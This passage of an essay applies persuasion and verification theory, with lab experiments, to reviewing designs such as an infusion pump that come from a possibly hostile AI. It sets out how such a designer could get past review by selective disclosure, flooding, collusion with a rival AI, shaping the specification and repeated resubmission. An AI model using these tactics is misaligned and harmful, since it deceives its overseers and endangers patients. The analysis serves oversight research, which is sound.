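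### When the designer also builds the design

In these games the design is random, and the designer only chooses what to show. A hostile designer also chooses the design. It can build (9, 1), show the 9, and get past every threshold in the table. The reassuring ratio of 15 good designs to 2 bad ones no longer applies, because it came from random designs.

Who chooses the check matters a great deal here. If the reviewer tosses a coin after the design is final to pick which of two aspects to check, and demands a score of at least 6, every bad design fails at least half the time. Even a clever designer can't avoid this, because no bad design scores that high on both aspects. However, the reviewer also rejects some good designs.

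Choosing at random what to check helps even when chance determined the design, if the danger depends on how two facts combine. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. Each witness has nine possible testimonies, so there are 81 combinations. A judge who hears only one testimony learns nothing useful. But the judge can require the lawyer to state both testimonies first, then question a witness chosen at random. If the witnesses actually agree, the lawyer has to misreport one of them, and the judge catches this half the time. Across the 81 combinations, this rule produces 4.5 errors on average, compared with 8 for the best rule without randomness.

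The pump's misleading dose limit works the same way, because the limit and the definition of a session each look fine on their own. To use the judge's method, a reviewer needs the designer to commit to a full account of the pump before anyone draws the item to check.

### Suggestions and random checks

The designer can steer the reviewer even when the reviewer decides what to inspect. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) models a seller whose product has several attributes, each good or bad, and a buyer who can inspect only one. The seller names the product's few best attributes without saying whether they are good. The buyer is free to ignore this suggestion, but inspects one of the named attributes at random and buys the product if that attribute is good.

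In one of their examples, a product has four attributes, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. A buyer who inspects an attribute at random finds a good one 50% of the time. If the seller names its three best attributes and the buyer inspects one of those at random, this rises to 60%. It is 70% if the seller names its two best and 80% if it names only the best one.

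The buyer understands all this and may still follow the recommendation. Inspecting the recommended attribute rather than another changes the purchase decision only if the recommended attribute is good and the other is bad. If the product is still worth its price in that case, the buyer does better to follow the recommendation.

A more demanding buyer is harder to steer. Suppose the product is worth 1 for each good attribute. Naming the best attribute works up to a price of about 1.67, naming two works up to 2, and naming three works up to about 2.33. Above that, no message helps the seller, although a buyer who inspects at random would still sometimes buy at prices up to 3.

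The seller can gain without reducing the buyer's average profit. At a price of 2, the buyer earns the same average profit by following a recommendation of two attributes as by inspecting at random. But a product with only one good attribute now sells half the time instead of a quarter of the time. The buyer makes up for these bad purchases by buying more of the products with three good attributes. This is a fair trade if a bad purchase wastes one unit of money, but not if it kills patients.

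Ball and Gao also prove a limit on what any single inspection can achieve. A product with 99 good attributes sells, on average, at least 99% as often as one with 100, because its seller can send the same message as the seller of the better product, and the buyer will notice the difference only by inspecting the missing attribute.

*Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) seems at first to contradict this, because it finds that one random check can reveal everything. In its example, a programmer has a maths skill of 6 and a coding skill of 3 and wants an employer to think the total is as high as possible. The employer can test only one skill. It asks the programmer what share of the total is maths, and tests maths with that probability. An honest programmer says two thirds. The employer can then work out the untested skill from the tested one: a 6 in maths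 implies a 3 in coding, and a 3 in coding implies a 6 in maths.

The programmer can't expect to gain by lying. A programmer who scores 6 in maths and 3 in coding might claim that maths makes up half of the total. The employer is then equally likely to test either skill, and infers a total of 12 if it tests maths or 6 if it tests coding. The average is 9, which is the true total. Every other lie also averages at most 9, so the employer can expect the truth.

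The method works because each skill adds to the total separately. With two aspects, Carroll and Egorov show that full learning is possible only if the two together are never worth more to the sender than the sum of what each is worth alone. Full learning is therefore impossible if the value is the lower of the two skills. Someone with skills of 1 and 0 would then want to pass for someone with 1 and 1, and the employer can prevent this only by always testing the second skill. To stop someone with 0 and 1, it must always test the first, but it has only one test.

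Safety usually depends more on the lower of two skills than on their sum, since a perfect alarm doesn't make up for a pump that doubles the dose. The encouraging result therefore fails in the cases that matter most here, and the reviewer would have to check every property that could be fatal by itself.

In Carroll and Egorov's model, the worst punishment for a liar is that the employer thinks they have no skill. If a random check has a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding the designer's one lie, only a punishment about 4,000 times as large as the designer's gain from acceptance would deter it. Such a heavy punishment might work on a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it is much less promising for an AI that expects acceptance to put it beyond anyone's reach.

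### How flooding works

A designer can also let the reviewer read anything but supply more material than they can check. Suppose a reviewer can read 50 items carefully and only one item contains the defect. If they choose items at random from 500, they have a 10% chance of finding it. With 5,000 items, the chance falls to 1%. A reviewer who reads from the beginning does worse, because the designer can put the defect near the end.

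The chance of finding the flaw falls faster as the file grows if the reviewer has to connect two items. To see what is wrong with the pump, they must read both the dose limit and the definition of a session. The chance that 50 random items include both is about 1% in a file of 500 items and about 0.01% in a file of 5,000, so making the file ten times longer cuts the chance by a factor of about a hundred.

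Whether the designer wants to flood the reviewer with information depends on what the reviewer would do without it. Persson (2013), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, models an expert who wants a decision maker to take some action, such as signing up for a credit card. If the decision maker is already inclined to sign, learning more can only put them off, so the expert would prefer to disclose nothing. If the law requires the expert to disclose an awkward fact, it buries that fact among irrelevant ones, and it adds more of them as they become easier to produce. An AI could produce them with very little effort.

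Persson cites a Pew Health Group analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest US banks. The median disclosure document was 111 pages, and no bank put the key information about fees on a single page.

If the decision maker is inclined to refuse, the expert's incentives reverse. It has to change the decision maker's mind, so it wants a simple product and a clear explanation. A reviewer who refuses by default therefore gives the designer a reason to make its design easy to understand. The designer will still prefer to explain whatever looks best, so refusing by default helps against flooding but not against selective disclosure.

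A reviewer could respond to flooding by rejecting any submission above a set length. If the limit is 50 items, the reviewer can read everything, and the designer can no longer hide a defect in item 2,713. Persson's analysis supports this in principle, since people with limited attention can gain by restricting who may compete for it, even if they lose some choices.

However, a limit on length replaces flooding with selective disclosure. If the designer has 5,000 true items and may submit 50, it can choose 50 that leave out the defect. By the count used earlier for messages, that is about 400 bits of choice. The reviewer should therefore set the contents as well as the length.

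The designer can also make the product itself more complex. In another of Persson's models, the expert splits the product's costs and benefits into ever smaller parts, as a landlord might split the rent into fees for parking, laundry and maintenance. Each part becomes so small that learning about it doesn't change the decision maker's choice. In the limit, they do no better than if they had read nothing. Persson concludes that disclosure rules can't fix this and that regulators may have to restrict the product itself. For a reviewer, that would mean refusing designs too complicated to describe in 50 items, including some good ones.

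### Setting one AI against another

Reviewers could also ask a second AI to find what the first one left out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether such competition brings out the truth. It may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows which facts to ask about and what the parties want, because scepticism is then enough to bring out the truth. Without this knowledge, competition isn't enough in general, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica's restatement, the condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, at least one of the parties wants it known.

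A judge can learn the truth from opposed parties even when they have little evidence. Lipman and Duane Seppi showed this in 1995, and Lipman's lectures illustrate it with two lawyers. The first wants the judge to award high damages and the second wants low damages. Only the second has evidence, and it can rule out only one figure. The first lawyer names an amount. The judge awards that amount unless the second lawyer refutes it, in which case the judge awards whatever the second lawyer proposes.

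Say the true damages are $40,000. If the first lawyer claims $90,000, the second proves this wrong and proposes nothing at all. So the first lawyer does best by claiming $40,000, which the second can't refute. The judge reaches the right answer without knowing what range of damages is plausible, or even what each lawyer wants. But the scheme fails if both lawyers have to speak at once.

In the pump example, the first AI would claim that no sequence of events causes an overdose, and a rival would have one chance to show such a sequence. A sequence like "start the infusion, change the battery, press the button" is short however long the designer's file is, and a trusted simulator could replay it. This deals with flooding. It also helps with properties the reviewer has never thought of, because the reviewer can't infer anything from silence about them, but the rival can bring them up.

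The reviewer would still have to judge whether what the rival shows is harmful. A rival that gains from every refusal will exaggerate harmless oddities. More rivals can also mean more to read. In Persson's model of several experts competing for attention, easier access helps the decision maker at first, but eventually poor proposals become so numerous that the decision maker stops looking for good ones.

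The arrangement depends most of all on the two AIs wanting different things. If the second lawyer secretly wants high damages too, the first can claim any amount, the second will stay silent, and the judge will award it. The judge is worse off than one who had never heard of the scheme, because they have learned to treat an unrefuted claim as proven.

The effect of partial collusion depends on who can disclose. Lipman describes a model by Onuchic and Ramos in which two team members each want to show their own quality to an outsider, but a single report reveals both. If either member can publish the report alone, the same unraveling as before leads to full disclosure. If both must agree, either can block the report, and the outsider doesn't learn who did. When each quality is a whole number from 1 to 9 and all 81 pairs are equally likely, both members agree only if each quality is at least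 5, which happens in 25 pairs. A reviewer who uses two AIs should therefore let each report without the other's consent, though neither will use that right if they share the goal of getting the design accepted.

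## What fixing the specification in advance can and cannot guarantee

A hospital that can't rule out collusion between its AIs can still fix the specification in advance, so that the hospital chooses which properties get verified. A short argument shows what this achieves, however clever the designer is.

### The worst design that passes

If a specification S is fixed in advance, a hostile designer will submit the most harmful design that satisfies S. If the designer can also talk the reviewer into other specifications, it can choose from every design that satisfies at least one specification the reviewer might accept. Provided that the reviewer might have accepted S anyway, this larger set includes every design that satisfies S, so its most harmful design is at least as harmful. Under that condition, fixing S never makes the worst case worse.

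Suppose a hospital could end up accepting any of three specifications for a pump, and the worst pumps they permit would kill nobody, 2 people and 500 people respectively. A persuasive designer gets the hospital to accept the third and supplies the pump that kills 500. Fixing the first specification in advance would prevent these deaths, but fixing the third would leave the hospital no better or worse off than if the designer had persuaded it.

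The proviso matters because people can fix a specification that is worse than any they would have agreed to later. A hospital in a hurry might finalize a list of requirements that omits batteries, although a nurse would have asked about them at the first meeting with any supplier.

Fixing S in advance protects the hospital only if every pump design that satisfies S is tolerable. This is a demanding standard, because people who write requirements for an honest engineer rely on the engineer to be sensible about everything they left out. Here they can't rely on the designer for that.

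The assumptions also have to be fixed in advance, because adding one can let in designs that would otherwise be excluded. If the hospital assumes that nobody changes the battery during an infusion, the proof doesn't have to cover what happens when someone does. Two assumptions that contradict each other let in every design, because anything follows from a contradiction. Adding a required property, by contrast, can only remove designs from the permitted set, so it can't make the worst case worse.

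### Six features and three checks

Suppose a pump has six features, each either sound or defective. Four are essential to the patient's safety. The hospital can verify only three features, because it doesn't have the staff to turn more than that into precise properties, though the proof checker could handle many more.

If the hospital publishes a fixed list of three of the four essential features, the designer puts a defect in the fourth, and the hospital never catches it. If the designer picks the list, it chooses the two inessential features and one essential one, so it can put defects in the other three essential features. The hospital could have fixed the same list by mistake, but no list of three features would be worse.

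The hospital could also wait until the design is final and then draw three of the six features at random. Any given feature appears in 10 of the 20 possible draws, so the hospital catches a single defect half the time. If there are two defects, only 4 of the 20 draws miss both, so it catches at least one 80% of the time.

| Who or what picks the three checks | Chance of catching one essential defect | Two | Three |
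|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital, which publishes three essential features beforehand | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The designer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A random draw from all six, after submission | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| A random draw from the four essential ones, after submission | 75% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the designer puts its defects where the hospital is least likely to find them. The published list works very well if the designer needs two defects, but not at all if it needs only one.

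A published list of requirements also helps people who want to cheat. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) begins with a man who asked a hostess in Tel Aviv how to get into a full bar. She told him he would need a friend inside, so he said he had one. In the paper's model, a listener announces the conditions for acceptance, and these screen out undeserving speakers only because speakers have a limited ability to invent a false story that meets them. A fully rational speaker can always meet them.

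Proofs are better than someone's word, since a property can be proved only if the design has it. But a list of required properties fixed in advance still shows the designer which other properties it can leave out, much as published vehicle emissions tests showed carmakers what would go untested. The designer needs to know which properties to prove, but only once the design is finished. The reviewer can therefore select them after the design is submitted, so that the designer has to work without knowing which ones will be checked.

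But the draw can only include features that someone has listed. If nobody at the hospital has thought of battery changes, they aren't among the six, and drawing at random won't reveal the fault.

The hospital also has to carry out the checks, and it may be tempted not to. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), explains why costly checking needs commitment. If the checks deter cheating, the hospital expects every one of them to come back clean, so each looks like a waste of money. A designer that expects the hospital to skip the checks for this reason will cheat. The hospital could avoid the problem by giving the draw to someone whose only job is to do it.

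### Why a 50% chance of detection may not deter

A 50% chance of being caught might deter an ordinary company, which could make money from a safe pump instead. A designer whose only aim is to get a fatal pump into use gains nothing from a safe one. If the hospital responds to a failed check by sending the design back for correction, the designer also loses nothing by submitting a fatal design.

A designer whose attempt is detected can try again. If it makes ten independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of detection, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.9%. Even with a 99% detection rate, that chance still passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

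The hospital can stop this by excluding a designer after its first failed check, but this will exclude some honest designers too. If a fifth of honest designs have one accidental defect, the random draw from all six features catches half of those defects, so the hospital turns away 10% of honest designers. The hospital also has to exclude copies of the same AI, and perhaps closely related AIs, which might leave it with no designers.

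### When commitment adds nothing

Economists measure the value of commitment by comparing the most a reviewer can get by announcing a binding rule first with the most the reviewer can get in an equilibrium where they decide after seeing the evidence. In several well-known disclosure games, the difference is zero. If those results applied here, a sensible reviewer could do just as well without committing to a rule in advance.

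*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) proves such a result for accept-or-reject decisions with finitely many possible situations. One of its examples is a television producer who wants a guest with strong views. Of the candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% are pretenders who can talk like either, and 30% are ignorant and can only stay silent. The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who talks like a hawk or a dove. This rule gets only the pretenders wrong, so its error rate is 30%, compared with 40% if the producer invites nobody.

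The producer might want to break this rule after hearing a candidate talk like a dove. If every pretender talks like a dove, there are 30 pretenders for every 20 doves, and the producer should refuse everyone who talks that way. But if the pretenders split evenly between the two acts, there are only 15 for every 20 doves, and the producer would want to follow the rule. Pretenders lose nothing by splitting evenly, because either act gets them invited. The rule can therefore hold in equilibrium even if nothing binds the producer to it.

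Deciding at random whether to accept doesn't help in this model either. Randomness helped in their earlier model, with the lawyer and the two witnesses, because it determined which evidence the listener examined.

Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, found a condition that also covers decisions with more than two options. The listener's utility must be a concave transformation of the speaker's, which roughly means that each further step towards what the speaker wants is worth less to the listener than the last. With two options there is only one step, so the condition always holds.

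A third result, from *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016), is that a principal may gain nothing by announcing a reward policy in advance. It applies when the principal wants the reward, such as a salary, to be as close as possible to the right level, while the agent always wants more and can reveal all or only part of its evidence. In the paper's example, half of all professors have no evidence of their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with bad news hide it, so the dean pays 90 to those with good news and 50 to everyone else, which is their average worth. Announcing a salary policy first wouldn't improve on this. To get professors to reveal bad news, the dean would have to pay them at least as much as those with no evidence, although they are worth half as much.

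Small changes in what the principal wants can overturn such results. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an agent whose type is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Every type except 1,000 can prove its number, and 1,000 is twice as likely as any other. The agent wants the principal to guess as high a number as possible. If the principal wants only to be exactly right, they will guess 1,000 whenever the agent stays silent, so every type stays silent and the principal is right 2 times in 1,001. If the principal instead commits to answering silence with 0, every type except 1,000 proves its number and the principal is right 999 times in 1,001. But if the principal wants to keep the squared error small, commitment adds nothing. They answer silence with a number just under 62, and only 1,000 and the types from 1 to 61 stay silent.

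Ben-Porath and colleagues give a condition that covers the earlier results. Commitment adds nothing if, under some optimal rule, the principal doesn't care which of the agent's best replies the agent chooses. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, weakens this condition. In games where the agent has finitely many strategies, commitment adds nothing if a slight change to the best rule can't cause a sudden drop in what the principal gets. He also constructs a game with two types and three actions where this weaker condition fails. The agent is indifferent between two messages, a tiny change in the rule makes it switch, and commitment has value.

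### Where the conditions fail

In the results where commitment adds nothing, the agent does not choose the quality of what the reviewer judges. This is the biggest difference from the case of a hostile designer. *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment* (Preusser, 2022) studies an agent who can secretly influence a proposal's quality before trying to get it accepted. Without commitment, the principal typically does no better than by deciding with no information, but with commitment the principal can do strictly better.

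Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 10, the designer can't change its average of 4, and the hospital breaks even at 6. The designer can easily gamble on the outcome. If the hospital accepts anything rated 6 or above, the designer chooses a gamble that gives a 6 two thirds of the time and a 0 otherwise. The hospital accepts the 6s and gains nothing from them. If the hospital commits to refusing anything below 8, the designer chooses a gamble that gives an 8 half the time and a 0 otherwise, and the hospital gains 2 from each 8. But the hospital must then refuse a 7 if one turns up, even though it would be better off accepting it.

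Preusser's agent wants only acceptance, but a hostile designer also cares what the reviewer accepts, which makes the condition from Ben-Porath and colleagues fail badly. Every design that satisfies S gets the same "yes", so a designer that wanted only acceptance would be indifferent among them, though the hospital cares very much which one it gets. Theorists commonly assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, whereas a hostile agent does the opposite.

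Reviewers may also have more than two options. Glazer and Rubinstein give a three-action example in which commitment matters, and it can be adapted to pumps. Suppose 40% of pumps are fit for every ward and 60% are fit only for intensive care. The designer of a limited pump can prove the limitation, while the designer of an unlimited pump has no limitation to prove. Both designers most want approval for every ward, then approval for intensive care, then refusal. The hospital gains 1 from a correct approval and loses 1 from a wrong one.

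The hospital's best rule is to approve pumps for intensive care if the designer admits the limitation and to refuse all others, for an average gain of 0.6. The designers with the better pumps are then the only ones who stay silent, so the hospital has to refuse pumps it knows are fit for every ward. If it approved them, all the designers would hide their limitations. If the hospital cannot commit to a rule in advance, its best option is to approve every pump for intensive care, for a gain of 0.2.

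Even when commitment adds nothing in theory, the reviewer may need it to reach the right equilibrium. Hart and colleagues point out that Glazer and Rubinstein's and Sher's results guarantee a good outcome in some equilibrium, but not in all of them. The television producer could also end up in an equilibrium where every candidate stays silent, because the producer would take anyone who spoke for a pretender. Hart and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that agents lean towards the truth, revealing all their evidence when they gain nothing by hiding part of it. That assumption is reasonable for professors but would be reckless for an AI that wants the hospital to make a mistake.

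The theorems also assume that the reviewer draws the correct conclusion from any evidence. In the earlier game with two numbers from 1 to 9, the best threshold is 7, whether the reviewer announces it in advance or works it out on the spot. If the designer persuades the reviewer to lower it to 6, the reviewer makes 20 errors instead of 15. For this reviewer, writing down the 7 the day before prevents five errors, even though commitment has no value in the theory.

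The person who wrote the number down is also fallible. They might have written 6, and then they would be stuck with it. The advantage of writing it down before the designer speaks is that the designer doesn't choose the mistake, though the designer can still exploit it.

Preusser mentions a 2020 result by Silva that commitment is also valuable when evidence is imperfect. A valid proof is perfect evidence that a design satisfies S, but only imperfect evidence that the design is safe. When reviewers don't know all the properties that matter, they can't infer anything from the designer's silence about the ones they don't know, or include them in S. Committing to S in advance therefore protects only the judgements people have already made.

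### When the designer says it can't be done

A designer can pressure the hospital into dropping a requirement by repeatedly failing. It might also offer an excuse, such as that no pump could have one of the required properties or that the proof is too hard to find.

The hospital can ask the designer to prove some of these excuses. If two requirements contradict each other, the designer can usually give a short proof, which the proof checker can confirm. "True but unprovable" is a weak excuse when the device is a pump. If a device has finite memory and the model allows finitely many inputs at each step, a computer could in principle settle any ordinary question about its behaviour by checking every case. The designer can plausibly say, though, that this would take too long.

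Failure should also make the hospital more suspicious. Suppose one designer in ten is hostile and always reports failure, while honest designers report failure 30% of the time. After a reported failure, the chance that the designer is hostile rises from 10% to 27%. The hospital therefore has more reason to keep the specification unchanged after a failure, even though that is when it is most tempted to weaken it. A hostile designer could avoid this added suspicion by reporting failure only as often as honest designers do, but it would then have fewer chances to get the specification weakened.

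Advocates of proof-only AI proposed a list of fallbacks, ranked before the first question, which keeps the designer from choosing which requirements the hospital drops. The hospital can also take the same specification to another designer or keep the pumps it has. If it decides to weaken a requirement, it can treat the result as a new specification, ask again whether it could accept any pump that satisfies it, and start over with a designer that had no part in the failure.

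All of this takes time. If the old pumps kill three patients a year and the designer was telling the truth, each year the hospital holds out means three avoidable deaths. The people who see those patients will want to compromise, and the designer may be able to wait as long as it takes. The hospital could leave the decision to people who never deal with the designer and don't answer for the delay. They would be harder to wear down, but they would know less about the wards. Whether organizations keep their specifications closed under this pressure is an empirical question.

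### Help with the drafting

Fixing the specification "in advance" has to mean fixing it before any AI with the designer's aims can influence it, which may be earlier than the hospital thinks. Suppose the hospital drafts the specification in March with the help of an AI assistant, closes it in April, and consults the designer in June. If the assistant and the designer are copies of the same model, the designer has already influenced the specification, and closing it makes that influence permanent. The worst-case argument is no reassurance here, because S is itself a specification that the designer persuaded the hospital to adopt.

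The influence can be less direct. The hospital might take its definition of a session from a library of standard definitions, or its model of how the drug acts from a published simulation, and an AI may have written either.

People could write the whole specification themselves, or rely on texts that experts settled before capable AI existed. This worked for the Riemann hypothesis, which has a short statement that mathematicians had already vetted. For a new kind of pump, old texts won't cover the new hazards. People working without AI will also write fewer properties and make more mistakes in them, so the hospital gets a specification that is independent of the AI but somewhat less adequate.

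As a middle course, the hospital can let an AI attack the draft but not edit it. The AI looks for a pump that satisfies every property in the draft and still kills a patient in a trusted simulation. The hospital runs the simulation, confirms the death, and writes the missing property in its own words. Each new property narrows the set of permitted designs, so a hostile AI can't use its attacks to get a worse design permitted, provided that people write the new properties correctly and leave the old ones alone. However, the AI can report ten minor gaps and keep a fatal one for later, so a long list of reported gaps is no evidence that none remain, though the staff may feel that they have been thorough.

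### Choosing among permitted designs

A designer that had no influence on S still chooses which permitted design to submit. People can remove this choice by drawing a permitted design at random or by requiring the shortest one, but they then lose the benefit of an honest designer's judgment. An expert engineer picks one of the best pumps that meet the requirements, whereas a random draw gives an ordinary one, and the shortest design may leave out everything that nobody thought to require.

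Another approach is to leave the AI fewer choices by specifying exactly what the pump must do in response to every possible sequence of inputs. Two pumps that satisfied this specification would behave identically, at least in the respects it covers. But the people writing it would have to make nearly all the decisions about the pump's behaviour themselves, which is much of the work they wanted the AI to do.

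Buying pumps from several unrelated designers would limit the damage any one designer could do. But the hospital would have to train its nurses on several machines, and nurses make mistakes when they switch between machines.

Closing the specification has a further benefit when the designer is merely self-interested. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a manager who cares only about the current share price and secretly picks one of two projects. One is certain to be worth 4, and the other is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0, which averages 3. The manager may later receive proof of the result and can choose whether to publish it. If investors expect the safe project, they price the firm at 4 when they hear nothing. The manager then does better by choosing the risky project, publishing a 6 and hiding a 0. If proof arrives half the time, this raises the average price to 4.5. So choosing the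 safe project can't be an equilibrium, although that project is worth more on average.

Requiring the manager to publish any proof that arrives removes this temptation, because the risky project would then bring an average price of only 3.5. A fixed list of required properties similarly stops designers from building for the tests they hope to show and leaving out the rest, but only for the properties on the list.

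### Explanations and warnings

The designer may also send a summary, a user manual or answers to questions. If the rule is to accept any design whose proofs pass, the reviewer doesn't need these to decide, but they can still do harm. A summary might persuade the reviewer to make an exception to the rule. A manual might lead nurses to use the pump in ways the proofs don't cover, such as changing the battery during an infusion.

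The hospital can delete the summary unread and have its own staff write the manual from the specification. Economic theory suggests that silencing the designer has a drawback. In the game that Ball and Gao analyse, a fully rational buyer never does worse by listening to the seller's recommendation, because the buyer can always ignore it. In one of their examples, a product has four attributes, is worth 1 for each good one, and costs 1.5. A buyer who inspects an attribute at random earns 0.75 on average, while one who inspects one of the two that the seller recommends earns 0.85. This gain depends on the seller not having built the product and the buyer not being fooled, and neither condition holds with a hostile designer.

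A more serious loss is that an honest designer that notices a missing property can't have it added to the specification. It can often build the safer pump anyway, since a design may have good properties that the specification doesn't require. But if the specification requires something harmful, such as the pump restarting by itself when the power returns, an honest designer that sees the danger still has to comply or submit nothing. Exceeding the specification also doesn't help if the fix involves a decision that belongs to the hospital, such as how many false alarms the nurses will tolerate.

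Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital leaves a fatal gap in 30% of the specifications it writes alone. Honest advice cuts this to 10%, and hostile advice raises it to 60%. A hostile designer exploits every gap, while an honest designer's pump has the fault that a gap allows only 1 time in 100, by accident. Taking advice is then worthwhile only if the chance that the designer is hostile is below about 0.7%. If the honest designer's accident rate is instead one in two, the limit rises to 25%. The case for refusing advice is therefore strongest when the fatal faults rarely occur unless a designer seeks them out.

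The hospital may be able to accept some advice safely. It could let the designer propose a new specification, provided the designer also proves that, under the old assumptions, every design satisfying the new specification satisfies the old one. The proof checker can check this proof, so nobody has to trust the designer's explanation. By the worst-case argument, a change that passes can't let in any design that the old specification kept out.

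The designer can still misuse its permission to add requirements. It could add so many that no pump satisfies them all, and then offer to help with a compromise. It could also defeat a random draw by adding requirements that only a fatal pump meets. A hospital that draws its pumps at random should therefore refuse any added requirement that its own staff can't explain.

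## Laboratory experiments on chosen evidence and rules set beforehand

The reviewers in these theories mostly draw the right conclusion from whatever they see. Economists have paid volunteers to play such games to find out what people actually do. They call the player who has the evidence the *sender* and the player who decides the *receiver*. The sender can't forge evidence and, like the designer, wants a favourable decision, while the receiver wants to be right. Most of the volunteers are students, so the experiments are better evidence about human reviewers than about superintelligent designers.

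### Who picks the card

Burdea and colleagues had 192 students at the University of Nottingham play the game with two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9. Each student was a sender or a receiver for 30 rounds, with a random partner each time. The cards made a good hand if they added up to at least 11. The sender looked at both cards and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver then saw one of the cards and accepted or rejected the hand. In half of the sessions the sender picked which card the receiver saw, and in the other half the receiver did. Senders earned 50 pence for each acceptance, and receivers earned 50 pence for each correct decision.

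When senders claimed a good hand and chose which card to show, they showed the higher one about 96% of the time. When receivers chose, they checked the card claimed to be higher only about 65% of the time, seemingly because they were trying to catch liars. Their checks exposed a false claim 30% of the time, and they then nearly always rejected the hand. If the claim was true, they usually accepted, even when the card was low. When the sender chose, receivers hardly ever saw a lie, because a sender with a 9 and a 1 would show the 9 and lie about the 1. These receivers decided mainly based on how high the card was.

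Receivers decided correctly 76.7% of the time when the sender picked the card and 78.2% when they picked it, not a statistically significant difference. In 2023 Burdea and colleagues published an expanded version with 540 students, including some receivers who saw no card. Those receivers were right only 52% of the time, so seeing a card helped a great deal whoever picked it. With an easier standard for a good hand (a total of at least 9), receivers were right 83% of the time when the sender picked and 87% when they picked, again not a significant difference. But each comparison used eight groups of players per version of the game, so it could easily miss a moderate advantage.

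The hands were random, which is one reason a hospital might be wrong to conclude that it can safely let the designer choose which properties to prove. The average combines two kinds of bad hand that differ greatly.

| Hands in the 192-student experiment | Number in each version | Sender picks the card | Receiver picks the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, no card above 6: accepted | 591 | 14% | 23% |
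| Bad, with a 7, 8 or 9: accepted | 218 | 68% | 44% |
| All bad hands: accepted | 809 | 28% | 28% |
| All good hands: rejected | 631 | 17% | 13% |

The two versions let through the same share of bad hands only because about 27% of the bad hands happened to contain a high card. Receivers made far more mistakes on those hands when the sender picked, and a hostile designer would build such hands on purpose.

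Accepting a bad hand and rejecting a good one also reduced the receivers' pay by the same amount. With the error rates in the table, if accepting a bad hand had been more than about 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a good one, receivers in both versions would have done worse than someone who rejected every hand. They would presumably have been stricter under that pay scheme, but the experiment can't show whether they would have been strict enough, or whether receivers in the two versions would still have done equally well.

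Receivers had other help that a reviewer may lack. They saw both cards after every round, so they learned at once whether the sender had fooled them. They accepted slightly less often over the first few rounds, then their behaviour settled. A hospital may learn about a fault only after patients die, and it may deal with a given designer just once. Everyone also knew there were exactly two cards and what values they could have. Burdea and colleagues warn that handing over control might hurt receivers more where claims and evidence are more complex.

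Finally, the senders were people, and about a fifth of those with bad hands admitted it. Using these admissions would have improved accuracy only slightly. When the sender picked the card, the best rule that ignored what the sender said (accept if the card is a 7 or higher) would have been right 81.0% of the time. Also rejecting hands that the sender admitted were bad would have raised this to 82.2%.

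Both figures are well above the 76.7% that the receivers achieved. The students would have done better to write down the threshold before the game and stick to it. Against perfectly strategic senders, the rule would still have been right about 81% of the time, because no sender can show a 7 that isn't in the hand. The experiment therefore supports writing the threshold down in advance, since these receivers did not work out the best rule during the game and follow it.

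### Three balls out of fifty

A real designer can choose from far more than two true facts. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students in New York that varied how many facts a sender could choose from. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and then drew balls from it, each marked A, B, C or D. As made up 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% in a yellow one. The sender could show the receiver up to three of the drawn balls in some sessions and only one in others. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher this estimate was.

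If the sender drew three balls and all three were As, the urn was almost certainly red (99%). Three As chosen from 50 balls told the receiver very little, because a sender with a yellow urn could find that many about 89% of the time. The chance of red was then only 53%. Three As chosen from ten balls were still informative. A sender could find them 90% of the time with a red urn but only 7% of the time with a yellow one, so being able to choose from ten balls helped honest senders much more than dishonest ones.

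Farina and colleagues used the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate to measure how much information got through. A correlation of 1 means that the estimates tracked the colour perfectly, and 0 means that they were useless.

| Balls drawn, up to three shown | In theory, with fully selective senders | Actual senders, ideal receiver | Actual senders and receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
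| 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Receivers understood that senders were selecting which balls to show. In the sessions with one ball shown, an A raised their average estimate to 82% if the sender had drawn only that ball, which is correct. If the sender had drawn 50 balls, the estimate fell to 64%, but against a fully selective sender it should have fallen to about 50%. On average, receivers were too optimistic in all six versions of the experiment, by 5 to 12 percentage points.

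The senders revealed more information than was in their interest, especially when they had 50 balls. Farina and colleagues traced this to a minority they call "deception averse". These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed bad ones when it was yellow, although they could have found three As. They made up 17% of the senders who could show three balls out of 50, and they earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best evidence. With one ball shown out of 50, an ideal receiver could have achieved a correlation of 0.38 with these senders, compared with 0.06 if all of them had been fully selective. So most of the information available in that version came from some students' reluctance to mislead.

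A hostile designer has no such reluctance, so the column for fully selective senders better shows how much a reviewer could learn from one. Even that column may overstate this, since the receivers knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn, and a reviewer usually won't know how many pieces of evidence the designer chose from.

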